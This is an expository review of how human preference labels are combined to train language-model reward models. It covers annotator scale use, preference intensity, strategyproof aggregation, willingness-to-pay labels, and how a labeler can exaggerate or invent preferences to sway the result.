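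Even the smaller effects are large enough to matter, but it is less clear that the removed ratings were worse. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at many levels of harm. An annotator who distinguishes a harmless question about self-harm from a dangerous one will have high variance within that theme, while one who rates every mention of self-harm as very harmful will have low variance. The measure could therefore count careful distinctions as inconsistency, which would also help explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. Filtering on this measure gives zero weight to half the annotators, and the remaining half has a different view of what is harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

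### Ratings on self-chosen scales

Another way to handle differences in how people use a scale is to let them choose their own scale and then use only the order of their ratings. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, did this with eight participants who rated video clips of simulated robots. Participants decided how many categories to use and could add more later. For example, if they saw a clip worse than one they had already put in the lowest category, they could add a new category below that one.

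People chose to use between 4 and 12 categories across the two tasks. The average was 6.2, with a standard deviation of 2.3, in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, and 6.6 in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward. The researchers released the ratings without rescaling them, so others can use them to study differences in how people use the scale.

Their loss draws one clip from each of a person's categories, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its category. Only the order of the categories matters, not the numbers a person assigns to them. With the participants' ratings, this method trained better-performing robots than an earlier one that needs fixed boundaries between categories.

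The researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant, so nobody's scale affected anyone else's weight. Pooling the ratings under the same loss would give more weight to participants who used more categories. If the model ranks n categories in exactly the wrong order, the loss is (n² − 1)/3, which is 5 for someone with 4 categories and 47.7 for someone with 12. Dividing each person's loss by n² − 1 would remove this difference.

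Clips in rarely used categories would still get extra weight. Some participants put only one clip in a category, and because the loss draws a clip from every category each time, that clip appears in every draw from that person's ratings. A favourite clip that is alone in the top category therefore has far more influence than a clip that shares its category with twenty others.

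## Counting strong preferences without rewarding exaggeration

Developers might want a response format to give more weight to people who care more, without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate. For a single pair of responses, no rule can do both. Suppose reporting a gap of 4 in favour of X makes the trained model more likely to write X than reporting a gap of 1 does. Everyone who prefers X, even slightly, wants the model to write X as often as possible, so they all do best by reporting 4. To remove that incentive, the rule has to treat the two reports alike, which means ignoring how strong each person's preference is.

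Developers can count strong preferences without rewarding exaggeration by requiring annotators to give something up, such as money or influence over other comparisons, when they report a strong preference. Otherwise, developers have to choose between the two aims.

### What ignoring intensity can cost

Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, when annotators always pick their favourite, pooled training on forced choices is equivalent to a strategyproof lottery in which a randomly drawn annotator decides. In the running example, the lottery picks X one time in three. Compared with a coin flip, it changes total utility by 2 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −0.33, while always choosing X would add 1. The lottery does worse than the coin flip because two times in three it draws an annotator who only weakly prefers the alternative.

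Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost total, whatever odds the designer gives each person. In their construction, one person cares strongly about a dispute and everyone else leans slightly the other way, and these preferences cancel exactly in the sum. Everyone also shares a very small preference about something else. Only the shared preference is left in the sum, so the best model is the one that satisfies it. But the dispute almost entirely determines each person's ideal model, so the model chosen by lottery does little to satisfy the shared preference, whoever is drawn.

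The table's example has ten people and two equally common questions. All ten share a preference of 0.1 towards X on question 1 and 0.1 towards Y on question 2, and each person's gap in the table includes this shared preference.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One person's utility of X minus Y | +9.1 | +8.9 |
| Each of the nine others' | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Sum | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Choice with the higher sum | X | Y |
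| Lottery's chance of X | 10% | 10% |
| Lottery's gain over a coin flip | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The best model gains 0.5 on each question. The lottery's gain and loss cancel, so on average it does no better than a coin flip. A majority vote on each question, which is also strategyproof in this setting, picks Y both times and does no better either.

Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in four datasets of human choices and found that it did not generally arise. The lottery still lost 15.7% of the best achievable gain for choices about who should receive a kidney, 26.0% for language model responses, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems. Losses were larger where majorities were narrower.

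The absence of the extreme pattern is only limited reassurance, because a few people who cared enormously would be hard to find in these data. The researchers estimated each person's utilities from that person's own forced choices, so a "strong" preference in their data means a consistent one.

Pooled training approximates the Borda count, which has a related fault. Halpern and colleagues report the standard criticism that it favors bland options over distinctive ones. They add that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win, so even the size of a majority no longer counts.

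Strength labels can recover some of what these methods lose. *Voting with Preference Intensities* (Kahng, Latifian and Shah, 2023) studies ballots on which people rank the alternatives and can mark where they like one much more than the next. It evaluates voting rules by distortion, a worst-case measure of how far the winner's total utility falls short of the best available. The paper designs near-optimal rules for such ballots and shows that traditional rules, which ignore intensity, can lose significant welfare.

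However, one "much better" label gives little information about the sum of the gaps. Suppose all annotators say "much better" when their gap exceeds 2 and "better" when it doesn't. One "much better" gap is then always larger than one "better" gap, but not always larger than two combined. The labels in the running example fit the actual gaps of 4, 1 and 1, which give X the higher sum, but they also fit gaps of 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which give Y the higher sum. The calculation also assumes that the labels are honest, but annotators who want their preferred option to win have a reason to say "much better" even when their gap is small.

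### Why strategic scores move to the ends of the scale

More levels don't solve this problem if people answer strategically. *Preference intensity representation* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2014) analyses additive voting rules, in which voters give points to the alternatives and the highest total wins. In range voting, for example, each voter scores every alternative on a scale such as 0 to 100.

In a large electorate, one ballot matters only if two alternatives are nearly tied. Each extra point a voter gives X then raises the chance of X overtaking a rival by about the same tiny amount. So either all 100 points are worth giving or none are, and a score of 60 is never better than both 0 and 100.

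Nuñez and Laslier call a ballot extremal if it is neither equivalent to abstaining nor a mixture of other available ballots. They prove that two additive rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same apart from a change of scale. In such elections, a 100-point scale therefore gives strategic voters no advantage over a choice between "approve" and "disapprove".

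The result does not hold for small electorates, where an intermediate score can be the best one. Suppose a voter likes W best, X second and Y least, and gives W 100 and Y 0. The two other voters' combined points might be 100 for W, 120 for X and 0 for Y, or 0 for W, 100 for X and 140 for Y. In the first case, W wins only if the voter gives X less than 80. In the second, W can't win, and X beats Y only if the voter gives X more than 40. A score of 60 works in both cases, while 0 fails in the second and 100 fails in the first. *Overstating*, an earlier paper on the same question, also finds that voters need not overstate when there are few of them, although adding more grades doesn't much change who can win.

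This exception requires at least three alternatives. With only X and Y, giving the favourite 100 and the other 0 is at least as good as any other ballot, however few people vote. Most preference data consist of pairs, so using a small pool of annotators does little to discourage exaggeration.

### How one labeler can mislead a reward model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a labeler can gain even more by inventing a preference about something nobody cares about than by exaggerating a real one. The paper analyses a method that estimates a separate reward function for each labeler, as a weighted sum of a response's features. The method then adds up these functions and chooses the policy with the highest total, using cautious estimates where data are sparse.

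Here is their example with illustrative features and numbers. Nine labelers care only about accuracy, and a tenth cares only about mentions of a certain product, each with a weight of 1. The first response scores just under 10 on accuracy and zero on everything else. The second scores zero on accuracy, 0.1 on product mentions and just under 10 on emoji, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, the first response wins by about 90 to 0.1.

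Now the tenth labeler answers as if they cared only about emoji, with a weight of 9. The second response has very slightly more emoji than the first has accuracy, so it narrowly wins. Its real total utility is 0.1, and only the tenth labeler benefits, by getting the product mention.

This attack works only if the attacker reports a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's. If the developers rescaled each labeler's weights to the same overall size, it would fail by about 90 to 10. It would also fail against an ordinary pooled reward model if everyone labeled this pair equally often. The nine honest labelers would nearly always choose the accurate response, giving it about 90% of the labels and a lead of about 2.2.

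Rescaling doesn't stop every lie, though. In a second example, one labeler values only brevity and another only warmth. A compromise response has 0.5 of each, and a curt one has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. If both labelers are honest, the compromise wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the compromise's total falls to 0.5 and the curt response wins. Even if the developers rescaled the first labeler's weights to their original size, the curt response would still win by 0.53 to 0.5.

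A similar lie defeats MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to protect whichever labeler fares worst, because a labeler who pretends to get nothing from a compromise appears to be the worst off. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose welfare floors, which give extra weight to anyone whose utility would otherwise fall below a set level. On the language model data, these floors removed the worst individual losses but lowered the average somewhat. Someone who overstated their losses could presumably get extra weight too.

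### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best total utility, where k is the number of labelers.

Suppose k labelers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them, and share a second choice worth just under 1. Everything else is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice has a total value of nearly k, while each favourite has a total of about 1. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule that uses no randomness and can select at least three different outcomes must always pick the favourite of one fixed voter. With ten labelers, such a rule gets about a tenth of the possible total.

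Randomness doesn't help, because a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of rules that each follow one voter and rules that can each choose only between two fixed alternatives. If there are many possible responses, a fixed pair will rarely include the right one.

This is a worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their method again estimates a separate reward function for each labeler, then takes the median of the labelers' weights for each feature instead of the average. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data.

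The method is approximately strategyproof. The upper bound on a labeler's gain from lying is proportional to sqrt(d/n) times a measure of how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the possible policies, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound. Some incentive to lie remains because errors in estimating the weights can change which labeler is at the median.

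The bound on the welfare lost has two terms, one proportional to sqrt(d/k) and one to k × sqrt(d/n), where k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons each one judges. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but raises the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must judge four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The method is supported by these proofs rather than by experiments.

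The welfare bound also has a problem, because its proof relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labelers grows. This is true if opinions about each feature are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If one labeler in ten gives a feature a weight of +10 and the other nine give it −1, the average is +0.1 and the median is −1, however many labelers there are. The bound therefore fails when a small group cares much more than everyone else.

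With perfect estimates, the method ignores intensity. If the developer can adjust every feature independently, the best policy turns a feature up when its median weight is positive and down when it is negative. With an odd number of labelers, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. In the running example, the median of +4, −1 and −1 is −1, so Y wins.

Charging people for their influence can, in principle, count strong preferences without rewarding exaggeration. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention research that adapts VCG, a family of payment rules, to RLHF, though they consider payments often impractical. Under such a rule, each person pays for the loss their report causes others. In the running example, A's honest report changes the winner from Y to X, causing a loss totaling 2 for B and C. A therefore pays 2 for an outcome worth 4 to A. If B exaggerates from 1 to 4, Y wins, but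 B must pay 3, the combined net loss to A and C. B does better by reporting honestly, because Y's win is worth only 1 to B.

### Willingness to pay

A payment rule requires everyone's preferences in units of money. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace a language model's worse response with its better one. The dataset contains more than 25,000 of these judgments, on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference data. Labelers said that each sample took roughly 6–10% longer when they named a price than when they only chose the better response.

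Whitfill and Slocum mainly want to compare how much different prompts matter. One model might correct a dangerous medical answer, while another improves the style of two harmless ones. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is much better if the medical correction is worth 100 and the style improvements are worth 0.2 each. They prove that no method using only choices can always find the best model, because the same choices can fit different trade-offs between prompts.

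Training does make such trade-offs. When the researchers followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell.

With prices, the training loss for a comparison is

(d − w)²,

where d is the better response's score minus the worse one's and w is the price. The prices look sensible in the examples they give. A labeler put a value of 6.34 on getting an explanation of common data structures instead of the error message "#NAME?", and 0.13 on a somewhat more formal answer about the nuclear family.

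A model trained on prices predicted held-out prices with 55.92% lower squared error than an ordinary DPO model. This is weaker evidence than it seems because DPO isn't trained to produce reward gaps in the units of the price data, so some of the difference may come from the scale of the predictions.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley-Terry model because the prices don't follow a logistic distribution. But the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair. It doesn't restrict how preference strength varies between pairs, so the argument doesn't seem to work.

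Money is a flawed unit for comparing people's preferences because a dollar usually matters less to someone who has more of them, so a rich person may offer more for the same improvement. Suppose A would pay $4 for response X, and B and C would each pay $1 for response Y. X wins by $4 to $2. If B and C became rich enough to offer three times as much for everything, Y would win by $6 to $4, even though nobody's feelings about the responses had changed. Whitfill and Slocum rule this out by assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same however much money a person has.

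Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeler's prices by that labeler's standard deviation. This removes the effect of wealth on the overall size of someone's offers, but also the effect of caring more about everything, as with PRISM's sliders. They justify the division on the grounds that multiplying a person's utilities by a constant doesn't change that person's preferences, but it does change that person's weight in a sum over several people. They say they want to optimise the developer's preferences, not combine those of different people, so this is a limitation only for other uses of their method.

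Because the payments are hypothetical, labelers lose no money by exaggerating. The researchers describe the prices as coming out of a fixed budget for all prompts, which should discourage exaggeration because money offered on one prompt can't be offered on another. A labeler could still concentrate their influence on one issue, as with rescaled slider scores.

### Comparing strength within one annotator's answers

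Developers can also limit an annotator's influence without using money, by considering only the order of that person's preferences by strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) divides comparisons into groups in which a sign of strength, such as a strength label or a fast response, is likely to have a consistent meaning. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking.

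For a group of two, let s1 be the reward gap for the stronger preference and s2 the gap for the weaker one, both measured as chosen minus rejected. The loss is

−log[exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2) + 1)] − log[exp(s2) / (exp(s2) + 1)].

The 1 comes from a reference point whose gap is fixed at zero. The model is trained to rank this point last, so the loss also favours scoring chosen responses above rejected ones. For a group with only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

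When both gaps are zero, the stronger preference pushes its gap up with strength 0.67 and the weaker one with strength 0.17. If they were two ordinary comparisons, each would push with strength 0.5. Labeling one preference as stronger therefore reduces the other's influence.

In the running example, suppose that A prefers X to Y and B and C prefer Y to X, and that this is the stronger of A's two preferences but the weaker of B's two and of C's two. If all gaps start at zero, A pushes towards X with strength 0.67, while B and C together push towards Y with 0.33, so training initially favours X. B can reverse this by ranking the preference for Y first, which raises the push towards Y to 0.83, but B's other preference then loses three quarters of its push. An annotator who calls every preference strong gains nothing over an ordinary vote, because identical labels can't be ranked.

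Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per comparison. For strength labels ("slight" or "clear") and response times, they grouped comparisons by annotator, so each group contained only one annotator's answers. They didn't group comparisons for the third signal, which was how far the four annotators agreed.

Agreement worked best. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. It also matched ordinary training's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. The annotators' own strength labels raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in categories and justifications, which obscured how long the choice itself took.

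Little evidence so far supports giving each annotator a personal scale. Giving extra weight to comparisons on which annotators agree has been more successful. This may well improve accuracy, but it doesn't give more weight to a lone annotator's strong preference, because that annotator's dissent makes the whole comparison count as weak.

### Whether paid annotators exaggerate

This matters less if annotators don't want to influence the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour, but they don't measure how often paid annotators do so. The motive seems weak for a typical contractor, who may never use the finished model, contributes a small part of the data and can't see what effect any answer had.

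Pay and continued employment probably matter more, and they may encourage conformity rather than exaggeration. NVIDIA removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. An annotator who expects such a check does best to guess the answer most others would give. Annotators who want to finish quickly would also distort labels, though not in any particular direction.

The motive to exaggerate is stronger for people with a stake in the result, such as activists or a company whose products a model might recommend. A public website where anyone can vote is more exposed to them than a screened group of contractors. Even among contractors, a few prolific annotators can have a lot of influence, as they did in Anthropic's data.

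Developers could test whether annotators exaggerate strategically by telling a random half of them that their labels will shape a model they will later use. If that half used the strongest labels more often than the other half on the same comparisons, the difference would be evidence of exaggeration.

But annotators can get extra weight without trying to, because the loss treats a habitual "much better" the same as a strategic one. The two groups of NVIDIA annotators who used strength labels so differently may have had no interest in the outcome.

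Which remedies work also depends on whether annotators exaggerate deliberately or out of habit. Making annotators give something up for more influence deters those who consider the tradeoff, but those who don't think about the result will keep using the strongest label. A rule that ignores the strength of labels, or gives every annotator the same total influence, limits both groups.

### When unequal weight is a fault

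Whether unequal weight is a problem depends on why developers ask people for judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play. In the extension model, they apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could handle themselves. In the evidence model, they provide independent evidence about some fact, which may be moral or social. In the authority model, they represent the wider population and have some right of their own to decide how the system behaves. Coyne argues that each role calls for different ways of collecting, checking and combining annotations.

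If annotators have authority, giving one of them twice the weight because they favour strong words is a fault, like counting someone's ballot twice. This is true whether each annotator gets one vote per comparison or an equal total to distribute as they like. Equal authority doesn't settle which of the two they should have.

Equal weighting can be a mistake when annotators supply evidence. Suppose several people independently judge which of two answers contains an error, and each is right with a known probability p, regardless of which answer contains it. If the error was equally likely to be in either answer beforehand, the best way to combine their judgments is to weight each person by log(p / (1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one person of the first kind should outweigh five of the second. A "much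 better" label should get extra weight if annotators who use it are right more often. Developers can check this against known answers and reduce the weight of people who are confidently wrong, but they have no comparable check on how much someone dislikes flattery.

Under the extension model, annotators are judged by their agreement with the designers. Stiennon and colleagues used annotators this way when they set a confidence threshold for each one based on agreement with the researchers. Removing someone who ignores the guidelines is quality control under this model, but under the authority model it would take away that person's vote.

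One dataset can involve all three roles, so Coyne's main recommendation is to divide annotation into separate dimensions and treat each according to its role. In the running example, suppose A strongly prefers X because Y gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, which B and C overlooked. A's judgment is evidence, and if A is right, it should override the majority. If A merely dislikes Y's tone, B and C should each have as much say as A. A single "significantly better" label can't distinguish these cases, but separate questions about accuracy and tone could.
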